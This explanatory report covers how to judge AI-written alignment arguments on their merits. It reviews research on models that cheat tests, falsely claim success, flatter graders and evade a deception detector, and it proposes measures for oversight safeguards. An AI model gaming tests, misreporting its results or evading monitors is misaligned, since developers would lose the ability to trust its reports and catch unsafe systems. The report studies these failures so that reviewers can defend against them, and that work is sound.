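# How to judge AI-written alignment arguments on merit rather than rhetoric

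## Why a convincing alignment argument may be wrong

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of its work is argument in prose, such as a paper that proposes a training method and gives reasons to expect it to work, or a developer's explanation of why a new model is safe enough to release. Language models can write such texts too. According to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a leading proposal is to let AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research as they become more capable.

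An AI-written alignment argument is a model's written case that an alignment method works or that an AI system is safe. The judge is the person or model that decides whether to accept it. The judge wants a sound argument, one whose premises are true and support its conclusion to the degree claimed. But what the judge feels on reading it is its convincingness, which is how far it moves readers towards its conclusion, whether or not it is sound. People routinely take that feeling as a sign of soundness, which works tolerably well between honest colleagues in the same field. There are reasons to think it works less well when a model wrote the argument. A safeguard is a step added to a review that is meant to make acceptance depend more on soundness and less on convincingness. One way to score a review is by its likelihood ratio, the rate at which it accepts sound arguments divided by the rate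 at which it accepts unsound ones.

### The detector memo

Suppose a developer asks a model how to make its next system honest, and the model writes a four-page memo. The memo and all its numbers are invented. It starts from an internal deception detector, a small classifier that reads the numerical activity inside a language model while the model answers, and that fires when this activity resembles the activity behind known lies. The memo proposes to penalize the model during training every time the detector fires. Its argument runs as follows:

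- The detector works. On answers it had not met before, it caught 96% of the lies and raised a false alarm on 2% of the honest answers.
- The penalty works. After training with it, the share of lies on a standard honesty test fell from 11% to 1%.
- Evasion is costly. A model could escape the penalty by lying in a form that the detector cannot read. But the model uses the same internal representation of deception to follow novels, spot fraud and understand other people's lies, so scrambling that representation would damage a great deal else.
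- Training takes the cheaper path. The penalty will therefore make the model honest and will not teach it to evade the detector.

The memo reads well and answers the obvious objection before the reader can raise it, but the answer has a gap. It gives a reason why scrambling the whole representation would be hard. To evade the detector, though, the model may need only a slight shift, made only when the model itself is lying and just large enough to fall below the detector's threshold. The memo doesn't show how hard that shift would be, or whether it would be harder than giving up lying. A hurried judge could easily miss this because the paragraph about novels and fraud seems to address the worry about evasion.

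### Which claims an experiment can settle

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work, including much of the research on making models more capable, aims to improve one crisp metric, so evaluators mainly check whether the number went up. Biologists and physicists ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was any good and which hypothesis fits the data, but new experiments keep correcting the answers. Carlsmith calls this normal science and includes mathematics in it, because people have strong methods for checking proofs. He calls the rest conceptual research. Experiments and formal methods don't help much there, at least not by the time somebody has to make a decision, so evaluators have to rely on thinking and arguing. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate,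 and he considers people's record of evaluating such work pretty weak.

Whether research counts as conceptual on Carlsmith's definition depends on how it can be checked, not on how much thought it took. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it doesn't count, because physicists could check it by its predictions and its mathematics. Some alignment research is empirical, such as counting how often a model cheats on a test and bringing the number down, or running experiments on how models generalize. But threat models, overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) are largely conceptual. So were the early proposals for supervising very capable models, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them.

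A conceptual question is one with no accessible ground truth and no agreed method of settling it, so progress comes from weighing arguments. The detector memo mixes such questions with ordinary ones. Anyone with access to the model can measure the detector's hit rate again and rerun the honesty test. The premise that internal representations are hard to change can also be partly tested, by training a small model under the penalty and then looking for lies by some other means. Carlsmith mentions a related experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which training against the bad intentions a model displayed in its written reasoning hid the model's cheating but did not remove it. A defender of the memo would answer, perhaps rightly, that written reasoning is easy to change and internal representations are not. But even if the small model passes, someone must still decide whether the result carries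 over to a far more capable model, which nobody can safely test by letting it lie when the stakes are high, and whether the lies in the detector's training set are the same sort of thing as the deception that developers fear. Those two questions are conceptual, and the memo's conclusion depends on both.

Readers who replied to the essay objected that this division makes empirical science look more self-sufficient than it is. One gave an example from neuroscience. Some sources say that a nerve cell reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters about one millisecond after releasing them, others say about ten, and repeating either measurement would confirm it. According to this reader, the one-millisecond studies timed how fast the chemical left the gap between the cells, on the assumption that reabsorption had removed it, when most of it had drifted away. More measurements would not expose that assumption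 until someone thought of it. The reader expected that some well-regarded empirical alignment papers also fail to measure what their authors believe they measure.

Carlsmith answered that his category concerns the tools for evaluation. If a model proposed the drift explanation, a laboratory could test it. The reader then raised a harder case, in which the model reports that it found no flaw. A judge can check a flaw that a model points out, but has no way to verify that the model didn't miss one.

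The objection gives a judge reading the detector memo a strong reason to examine its measured claims as well as the others. The 96% figure is a measurement, and it could be repeatable even if the detector responds to something that merely accompanied the lies in the training set, such as an unusual topic or a hesitant tone. Carlsmith's division is still useful for identifying where experiments can correct a mistake once somebody has thought of it.

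### Why errors in AI-written research may be harder to spot

Human researchers also write unsound arguments, but Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in a May 2026 paper that AI-written ones will be worse because reviewers will catch fewer of the errors. In their scenario, the AI researchers have no hidden goal and don't deliberately sabotage the work, yet the research program still ends in a convincing assessment that a dangerous model is safe.

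Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect trouble with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because nobody can spell out the criteria, but people do it reliably. Deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about future models is also fuzzy, and people may do it badly, with everyone erring in the same direction.

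The most important reason for the detector memo is optimization pressure. Developers train models on human approval, so training makes an error rarer only if raters notice it and mark the answer down. An answer whose error they miss earns as much approval as a correct one. The errors left in a finished text are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. The hole in the cost premise would be a typical example. Carlsmith lists a related problem, sycophancy, among the ways that evaluation fails. A sycophantic model produces content that plays to the biases and flaws of whoever is grading it.

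Models also make mistakes that people would not. An agent building a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden objective) might name the file scheming_test.py, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer probably wouldn't check for it. This reason seems weaker than the previous one, since a bizarre mistake can also be easy to notice.

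Several models or reviewers may agree on an argument because they tend to make the same mistakes, known as correlated errors. Copies of one model share weights, and different models share much of their training data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each report evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the evidence were independent, ten papers would be very reassuring. But if all ten assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails. Each paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but a conclusion that combines them as if they were independent can still be far too confident.

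Agents make this worse because they can produce more research than people can read carefully. As a result, there are more errors in total, reviewers feel pressure to hurry, and the hidden links between papers become harder to trace. Finally, a future solution for superintelligent systems may rest on concepts that no human can follow, in which case human review cannot find the error. The detector memo does not have this problem, because all its flaws can be explained in a paragraph of English.

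Bowkis and colleagues make their argument without an experiment comparing how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written and human-written research. Their evidence is that recent models have written compelling but false proofs, oversold unfinished work, and cheated. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures, which come from the developers' own reports, show models passing off failure as success. They can't be used to estimate how many errors go unnoticed, because they include only cases that somebody noticed. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

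They also explain why a modest rate of missed errors would matter. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. That mistake did no lasting harm. But if a developer accepts an over-optimistic safety assessment and releases the model, the error may not be discovered until the model causes a catastrophe.

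### What makes AI persuasive

All this would matter less if readers could tell when a persuasive text was wrong. The best measurements of that come from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a text conversation with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it. The researchers varied the model, its training and the rhetorical strategy in its instructions, and compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group whom no model had tried to persuade. They also had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

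Facts, or claims that looked like facts, persuaded people most, while storytelling, moral appeals and tailoring the message to the person had comparatively little effect. Models told to supply information moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

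Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but accuracy fell where persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. When the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies, without selecting for accuracy, open-source models gained 2.3 points of persuasion and lost 2.2 points of accuracy.

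In one test, a model told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also had no added effect after accounting for the total number of claims. These results don't show that falsehoods persuade better. More likely, pushing a model to say more makes it less careful, and the audience is swayed by the number of claims without holding the carelessness against it.

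The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted in June 2026), supports the same conclusion. It compared frontier models with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The models remained more persuasive after the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

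The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the models were limited to roughly human message length and speed. Without those limits, the models wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54. The limits reduced the models' checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%.

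The most relevant finding for judges is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) to participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

None of this research tested alignment arguments. The participants were members of the public who were paid about £12 an hour to give an opinion on British policy, and nobody asked them to look for errors. A specialist reviewing the detector memo has that task and knows more about the subject. Knowledge did help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. In the 2025 study, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, so a judge may be more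 easily swayed when questioning the model about its memo than when reading it. The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. This is less reassuring for a decision to release a model than for an election, because a judge may have to make that decision the same week.

However, those participants had an easier task in one respect. The false claims in the studies were factual, so anyone could look them up. The flaw in the detector memo is a missing step between statements that sound true, and an online search wouldn't reveal it. Nothing in the studies suggests that judges would be better at noticing a missing step than a false claim.

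### Whether judging is easier than producing

A judge may be able to recognize a good alignment proposal without being able to write one. Jan Leike, from whom Carlsmith takes the goal of a minimal AI system that can do alignment research as well as top human experts, has defended a careful version of this hopeful view. He considers a strong claim, that unaided people can tell good proposals from bad, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, training on human approval would be enough to get useful alignment research out of a model, because a judge who rejected some good proposals could ask for more. Leike thinks it is probably false. He is optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them, since the assistants can point out flaws that people would have missed. He adds that if evaluation were no easier than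 production, the field would be in trouble anyway, because nobody could persuade anyone else to adopt a good proposal written by a human.

Critics answer with a count. Take all texts of 10,000 bits, of which there are 2^10,000. Say that 2^200 of them are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of these are correct. The numbers are made up, and only the gap between them matters. A system that picks at random among the promising texts hits a correct one with probability

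2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100,

which is to say never. To do better, the system needs 100 bits of selection towards truth, and further selection for looking promising does not supply them. More scrutiny helps, but on the critics' figures not enough. If an expert who studied each proposal for five years would be taken in by only 2^150 of them, there would still be about 2^50 persuasive failures for every success.

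The counting argument proves too much, however. It applies equally to a person who sets out to write a convincing proposal, and people sometimes write correct ones. Its conclusion also stays nearly the same however good the judge is, until the judge is almost perfect, which is hard to believe when the question is about judging. Writers do not pick at random from all persuasive texts, so the chance that a convincing argument is correct depends on how its writer searched for it.

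The critics have a better argument here. People who trust a colleague's proposal rely on more than the text. They have reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right, so any mistakes are honest and haven't been selected for looking correct. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's detailed alibi partly because Bob could not have invented so much consistent detail. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. A judge reading the detector memo knows that training on approval shaped its author, and so needs more evidence from the text itself than a colleague's memo would have to provide. This also answers Leike's remark about human proposals, which come with a kind of assurance that the model's proposals lack.

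Both sides use cryptography as an example. Recognizing a good cipher is surely easier than inventing one, but it became easier only after people spent decades learning how to do it. One critic guesses that designing AES, a very widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning which attacks a cipher has to withstand. There is still no proof that AES is secure. Alignment researchers have had much less time to learn how to judge arguments, and the arguments they have to judge look more like philosophy than like ciphers.

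So not even Leike defends the strong claim. The weaker one depends on how many more flaws a judge finds with an AI assistant than without one, and on how many false objections the assistant persuades the judge to accept. An experimenter can measure both by deliberately putting errors into arguments and seeing who finds them. Neither number can be worked out from the count or the cipher.

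## How to measure whether a safeguard works

Measuring a safeguard requires counting the sound arguments it rejects as well as the flaws it exposes, because a reviewer who objects to every argument will catch every flaw. The likelihood ratio combines the two counts by dividing the acceptance rate for sound arguments by the rate for unsound ones. If the ratio is 1, the safeguard accepts both kinds equally often, so acceptance is no evidence that an argument is sound.

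### Working out the ratio

Suppose that 30% of the alignment arguments reaching a developer are sound. (The figures here are invented.) A review with no safeguards accepts 80% of the sound arguments and 60% of the unsound ones, a ratio of 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33. Out of 100 arguments, it accepts 24 of the 30 sound ones and 42 of the 70 unsound ones. The chance that an accepted argument is sound is therefore 24 in 66, or 36%, which is only slightly higher than the 30% before review.

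After the developer adds a safeguard, the review accepts 70% of the sound arguments and 20% of the unsound ones, a ratio of 3.5. That is 21 sound arguments and 14 unsound ones, so an accepted argument has a 60% chance of being sound. The review now accepts three fewer sound arguments and 28 fewer unsound ones than it did without the safeguard.

The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

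odds after acceptance = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 3/7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.33 gives 0.57, which is 36%, and multiplying by 3.5 gives 1.5, which is 60%. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If only 10% of the arguments were sound, an argument accepted by the better review would have a 28% chance of being sound.

Some safeguards only make reviewers more sceptical. Suppose reviewers assess 100 AI-written arguments, 30 of them sound, and accept 80% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. The developer then warns them that AI-written arguments are often wrong, and the rates fall to 40% and 30%. The ratio between the rates is still 1.33, and an accepted argument still has a 36% chance of being sound. The number of unsound arguments accepted falls from 42 to 21, but tossing a coin to decide whether to keep each accepted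 argument would have done the same. Rejections also become less informative, because a rejected argument's chance of being sound rises from 18% to 27%.

Real reviewers can be sceptical in this unhelpful way. *BadScientist* (2025) tested whether language models could tell fabricated research papers from genuine ones. With a prompt that asked only for detection, OpenAI's o4-mini flagged 64% of the fabricated papers and 74% of the genuine ones. A review that accepted every unflagged paper would accept 26% of genuine papers and 36% of fabricated ones, a ratio of 0.72, so acceptance would count against a paper. With the same method, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the genuine ones. Its ratio is much higher, at 8, but the review would reject about five in six genuine papers, and the ratio depends on the very few fabricated papers that were accepted. A study of a safeguard should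 therefore report both acceptance rates as well as their ratio.

Many studies measure how often a safeguard catches errors but not how often it raises false alarms. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and had two open-weight models review them. A short instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised the share of errors found from 12.1% to 22.2%. But Alharbi gave that instruction only for papers with inserted errors, so the models may have become better at spotting errors or may simply have objected more often.

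A ratio also holds only for the kind of arguments it was measured on, and it will be too optimistic if the writer can produce many drafts and submit the most convincing one.

### Planted flaws

To calculate either acceptance rate, experimenters have to know which arguments are sound. Nobody knows this for conceptual questions, so experimenters need a substitute. The most common one is the planted flaw, an error they deliberately add to an argument so they can count how often judges find it.

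The detector memo shows how such a test might work. An experimenter would write a fuller version of the memo, with added evidence that a slight shift below the detector's threshold is harder for the model to learn than honesty. A second version would omit that evidence but keep the conclusion. Each judge would read one version, and half of the judges would use the safeguard. With enough arguments of this kind, the experiment would yield an acceptance rate for each version with and without the safeguard, and so one ratio between the versions with it and one without it. The experimenter would know only that the fuller version has one fewer flaw, since it might still be unsound for another reason, such as the lies in the detector's training set being unlike the deception that developers fear.

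Researchers have run many tests like this on scientific papers, though usually to measure reviewers rather than safeguards. Early tests were small. In one by Liu and Shah, described in the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), models found the single error in 7 of 13 altered computer science papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were in citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a method that doesn't match the results, and each was subtle, clear or blatant.

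Three frontier models given the same one-sentence request for a referee report found 61%, 37% and 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Long instructions raised the weakest model's rate from 12% to 37% but barely changed the strongest model's. So the same safeguard can appear to work well or hardly at all, depending on which model does the judging.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every reviewer on clean copies of the papers. Their false-positive rate is the share of a reviewer's objections that were clearly false, not the share of clean papers that a judge would reject. The two rates can differ. On the machine learning papers, the long instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9, but its false-positive rate rose because its total objections fell from 131 to 69. The clean copies may also have contained real errors. The team's own reviewing system, Skepthical, raised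 106 objections to 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and a panel of models and automatic checks judged only 2.8% of them clearly false. To get a likelihood ratio from such data, one would need a rule for how many objections, and how serious, should make a judge reject a paper.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 conference papers. They used a model to map how each paper's claims and evidence support one another, then ranked each contradiction by its distance from a main claim. Their best system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that directly affected a main claim. They then ran it on preprints withdrawn because of real errors and compared its findings with the stated reasons for withdrawal. It found 26% of those errors when a similar objection counted as a match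 and 16% when only an exact match counted.

Part of that gap has other causes. The withdrawn papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning papers. Some of the stated reasons for withdrawal were also too vague to match, such as one that mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9. But when Teo and colleagues asked people to read 50 planted contradictions, the readers found that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. A judge can notice that kind of mismatch without understanding what is wrong with the argument.

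Planting a flaw that is hard to find takes some effort. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 kinds of error. The first set was so easy that the models solved the test at once, and getting good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In early trials for *FLAWS* (2025), models asked to write the errors sometimes produced superficial or stylistic ones, until the prompt specified a core conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text. Deletions are probably the better template for alignment arguments, since the flaw in the detector memo is also an omission.

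Current reviewing systems seem to have difficulty with errors of reasoning. *ProReviewer* (2026) includes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error that changed a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system reported 27% of the errors. It had recorded some of the others in its working log but left them out of the review. A safeguard that helps a judge notice flaws will not improve decisions if the judge ignores them.

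Even when planted flaws are subtle, detection rates for them are more likely to overstate than understate how well judges would do on a real AI-written argument. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in AI-written research to be the ones that human raters missed during training, and planted flaws have not gone through that selection.

### Questions that experts can answer

Experimenters can avoid planting anything by using questions with known answers and choosing judges who don't know them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for this purpose, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language with very few speakers. Each question comes with long written solutions, and experts have either confirmed that a solution is correct or marked the specific errors in its reasoning. An experimenter can therefore measure how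 often a judge accepts correct solutions and how often the same judge accepts flawed ones.

Recchia and colleagues found that frontier models' ability to criticize the solutions varied. They suggest using a model that does badly on a dataset as the judge for that dataset, and a more capable model as the system under supervision. This reproduces, on a small scale, the position of a person who has to assess work by an AI that knows more than they do. Experiments on debate often rely on a similar knowledge gap between the judge and the AI systems.

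These expert questions lack the difficulty that makes a question conceptual. An expert can mark the faulty step in a medical argument because medicine has agreed ways of checking claims. If a safeguard helps a judge with Lojban grammar, it may do so by passing on a fact that someone else already knows. But nobody knows whether today's honesty tests predict the behavior of much more capable models. Success on expert questions is still informative, since a safeguard that fails where the answer is known is unlikely to do better where it isn't.

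### Results that came after the training data

A third substitute is completed research that is too recent for the model to have learned about. An experimenter might give a judge an argument that a new training method will reduce lying, written before anyone tried the method, and then compare the judge's verdict with the method's actual effect.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) does something similar for research proposals. Models read the literature up to 2025 and write proposals, and the benchmark scores each one by how closely it matches what researchers in the same field published in 2026. The experiments cover six models, four research areas and more than 90,000 proposals. Publication is a doubtful standard, since researchers publish some unsound work and a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss. But in a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas matched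 no human paper, which suggests that most of these were weak ideas rather than good ones nobody had pursued. *TastyBench* uses a simpler standard, the rate at which a paper collects citations, which its authors suspect is flawed.

The experimenter also has to make sure that the model has not seen the results, which is difficult. One reader of *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a figure listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorized a paper, although the model came out in October 2025 and the paper in December. If a test for memorization can produce a false positive like this, it may well miss real cases too.

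This substitute works only for questions that research settles within a year or two, but a developer most needs a safeguard for arguments about systems that do not exist yet.

### Agreement among experts

When no later result will settle a question in time, the remaining standard is expert judgment. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used this standard at Anthropic in *TASTE* to measure how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They chose it because they saw no other ground truth for such work. Since people often disagree, they looked for cases where people agree.

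Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, so partners who simply persuaded each other could not inflate the figure. Before the discussions, the researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for revised judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. It rose to 83% when counting only proposals that the confident researcher had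 scored at least two points apart, but this left fewer than 20 pairs from the same question.

The finished test applies both filters and also compares proposals written for different questions. It has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the preference of one confident researcher, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would share that preference 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best model, Fable 5, gave the correct answer 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range expected by chance.

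Part of the gap between 60% and 77% reflects how well the models followed instructions rather than how well they judged research. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of the two proposals could also change a model's stated preference by up to 25 points, so anyone who uses a model as a judge should run each comparison in both orders.

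The researchers' discussions show what the filters remove. About 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal and 9% because somebody didn't know of earlier work, and a conversation can fix both. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Disputes over an argument like the detector memo are much closer to these last two kinds. A test built from high-agreement cases will contain fewer disagreements of these kinds, so a safeguard could do well on it and still not help with contested arguments.

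Experts can also agree and be wrong. All ten researchers came through two organizations, the MATS fellowship and the research center Constellation, and may share assumptions that other specialists would dispute. They also had only 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before the discussion. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this kind of setup gave the judges enough resources to form a considered opinion. A dataset of rated conceptual arguments is closer to the subject of this report, but it also depends on expert opinion.

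### A checklist for reading studies

Each of these substitutes is flawed in a different way, so a safeguard that raises the likelihood ratio on several of them has better support than one that does very well on a single substitute. Five questions help a reader decide how much weight to give a study.

- Who judged? Specialists, members of the public and models may miss different errors, and even frontier models differ by about 50 percentage points in how many planted errors they find. A result for one kind of judge may not hold for another.
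- What counted as correct? The answer key may be a planted flaw, an expert's solution, a later result or an opinion. The study should also include arguments that count as sound, and report how many of them the judges rejected both with the safeguard and without it.
- Was the wrong side argued equally well? If flawed texts are clumsier than sound ones, judges can sort them by style, and a capable model's unsound argument will not give itself away like that. One check is to show the texts to people who cannot follow the subject. If they can guess which ones are flawed, the test is too easy.
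- How large was the sample? Suppose judges accept 70% of 50 sound arguments and 20% of 50 unsound ones. The ratio is 3.5, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 6.3. Starting from 30%, an accepted argument could then have anything from a 46% to a 73% chance of being sound. The uncertainty is larger still if many of the items come from the same few papers or proposals.
- How far was the material from alignment arguments? A judge can find a contradiction between two passages by reading carefully. To find a missing premise about how future models will behave, the judge has to think of something that the text doesn't mention.

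## Recording beliefs and cruxes before reading

After reading a persuasive memo, a reviewer can't easily remember how likely its conclusion seemed beforehand or what evidence they would have asked for. So the first safeguard is to write both down before reading. The reviewer can then see which of their beliefs the argument changed, and whether those changes are enough to support the new verdict.

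The record is mostly a list of cruxes. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the conclusion.

### What to write down

Before opening the argument, the reviewer asks a colleague for its conclusion in one sentence, worded clearly enough to be true or false. "The penalty will help with honesty" is too vague. "A system trained with this penalty will not lie to its developers about anything important" is better. The reviewer then writes down:

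- a probability for the conclusion;
- two to four cruxes, each specific enough that another person could tell whether the argument deals with it;
- a probability for each crux, and the probability the conclusion would have if that crux were true;
- the findings that would raise or lower each crux, and by how much.

The findings a reviewer records have to include unwelcome ones. If a test result would raise the reviewer's confidence in a crux, the opposite result must lower it, or the reviewer has already decided.

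After reading, the reviewer gives a new probability for the conclusion before returning to the list of cruxes. For each crux, they note which passage bears on it, whether that passage contains any of the listed findings, and the crux's new probability. This stops them from raising a crux's probability just because they have come to like the conclusion.

The list of cruxes should stay hidden from the model that writes the argument. A model with access to the list could tailor its argument to it, and a developer who trained a model on such lists would select for arguments that change readers' minds on the listed cruxes, whether or not the arguments are sound.

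### Working through the detector memo

Suppose a reviewer hears the detector memo's conclusion and gives it a 20% chance of being true. They list three cruxes (all the numbers are invented):

| Crux | Probability | Conclusion if true | Conclusion if false | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slight shift below the detector's threshold is harder to learn than honesty | 30% | 55% | 5% | Small models trained with the penalty stop lying, confirmed without the detector (to 60%) | Small models keep lying undetected (to 10%) |
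| The detector responds to deception itself | 60% | 28% | 8% | It catches kinds of lies missing from its training set (to 80%) | It fires on honest answers about fraud (to 30%) |
| Results on today's models hold for far more capable ones | 50% | 30% | 10% | The result is the same at several model sizes (to 65%) | The result weakens as models grow (to 25%) |

The numbers in each row have to agree with the 20%. If H is the conclusion and C a crux,

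P(H) = P(C) × P(H if C) + P(not C) × P(H if not C).

For the first crux this is 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.20. The reviewer therefore has to estimate only three of the numbers and can calculate the fourth. The calculation also exposes contradictions. If the reviewer had written 80% instead of 55%, the first term alone would be 24%, more than the 20% they gave the conclusion.

If the reviewer later changes the probability of a crux and nothing else, the conclusion should move by

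change in P(H) = change in P(C) × [P(H if C) − P(H if not C)].

For the first crux the difference in brackets is 50 points, so every 10 points on the crux justify 5 points on the conclusion.

After reading the memo, the reviewer thinks the conclusion is 60% likely and goes back to the list of cruxes. The paragraph about novels and fraud has little bearing on a slight shift, and the memo contains neither of the findings listed for the first crux, so the reviewer raises that crux only from 30% to 35%, which justifies adding 2.5 points to the conclusion. The detector's 96% hit rate on new answers is some evidence for the second crux, so the reviewer raises it from 60% to 70%, which justifies another 2 points. Nothing in the memo bears on the third. Together the changes justify moving from 20% to about 25%, but the reviewer moved to 60%.

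Adding up the moves is an approximation that works here because they are small. It would count the same evidence twice if one passage had moved two cruxes for the same reason. The approximation can't explain a gap of 35 points. Even complete certainty about the first crux would have justified only 55%.

### When an unexplained change is legitimate

A gap like this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reviewer responded to something other than their own reasons, perhaps the memo's fluency or the impression that it had dealt with the objection. A good argument may raise a consideration that nobody had listed, and a review process that didn't allow for this would reject the most original arguments first.

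Suppose the memo had also said that nearly all of the model's lies came from one stage of training, which the developer has since dropped. The next system would then have little tendency to lie, even if evading the detector were easy. This does not change the probability of the first crux, but it raises P(H if not C), which the reviewer had put at 5%. If they now put it at 40%, and P(H if C) at 70%, the probability of the conclusion is 0.35 × 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 51%, so the reviewer would have a reason for most of the jump.

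The reviewer should write the new consideration down in a sentence and treat it as another crux, with its own probability and its own tests. Here they would ask for evidence that the dropped stage caused the lies. Sometimes the sentence just restates an old crux. "The memo showed that evasion is costly" is the first crux again, and the reviewer has already decided that the memo gives it little support. If they can't write the sentence, they have no reason to go above 25%.

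This exception is also the easiest way around the safeguard. A model can produce new considerations indefinitely, and in the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, how persuasive a message was depended largely on how many checkable claims it made. The list does not protect a reviewer who accepts every new point without checking it.

### How well people know their own cruxes

The procedure assumes that people can tell what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, put a lot of effort into testing this assumption. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants disagreed about whether AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues,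 describes what happened. They published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

Eleven of the 22 participants were concerned about the risk. The other 11 were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs every two weeks. In these meetings, they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. They spent ten minutes on each of 33 forecasts and about an hour on each of four.

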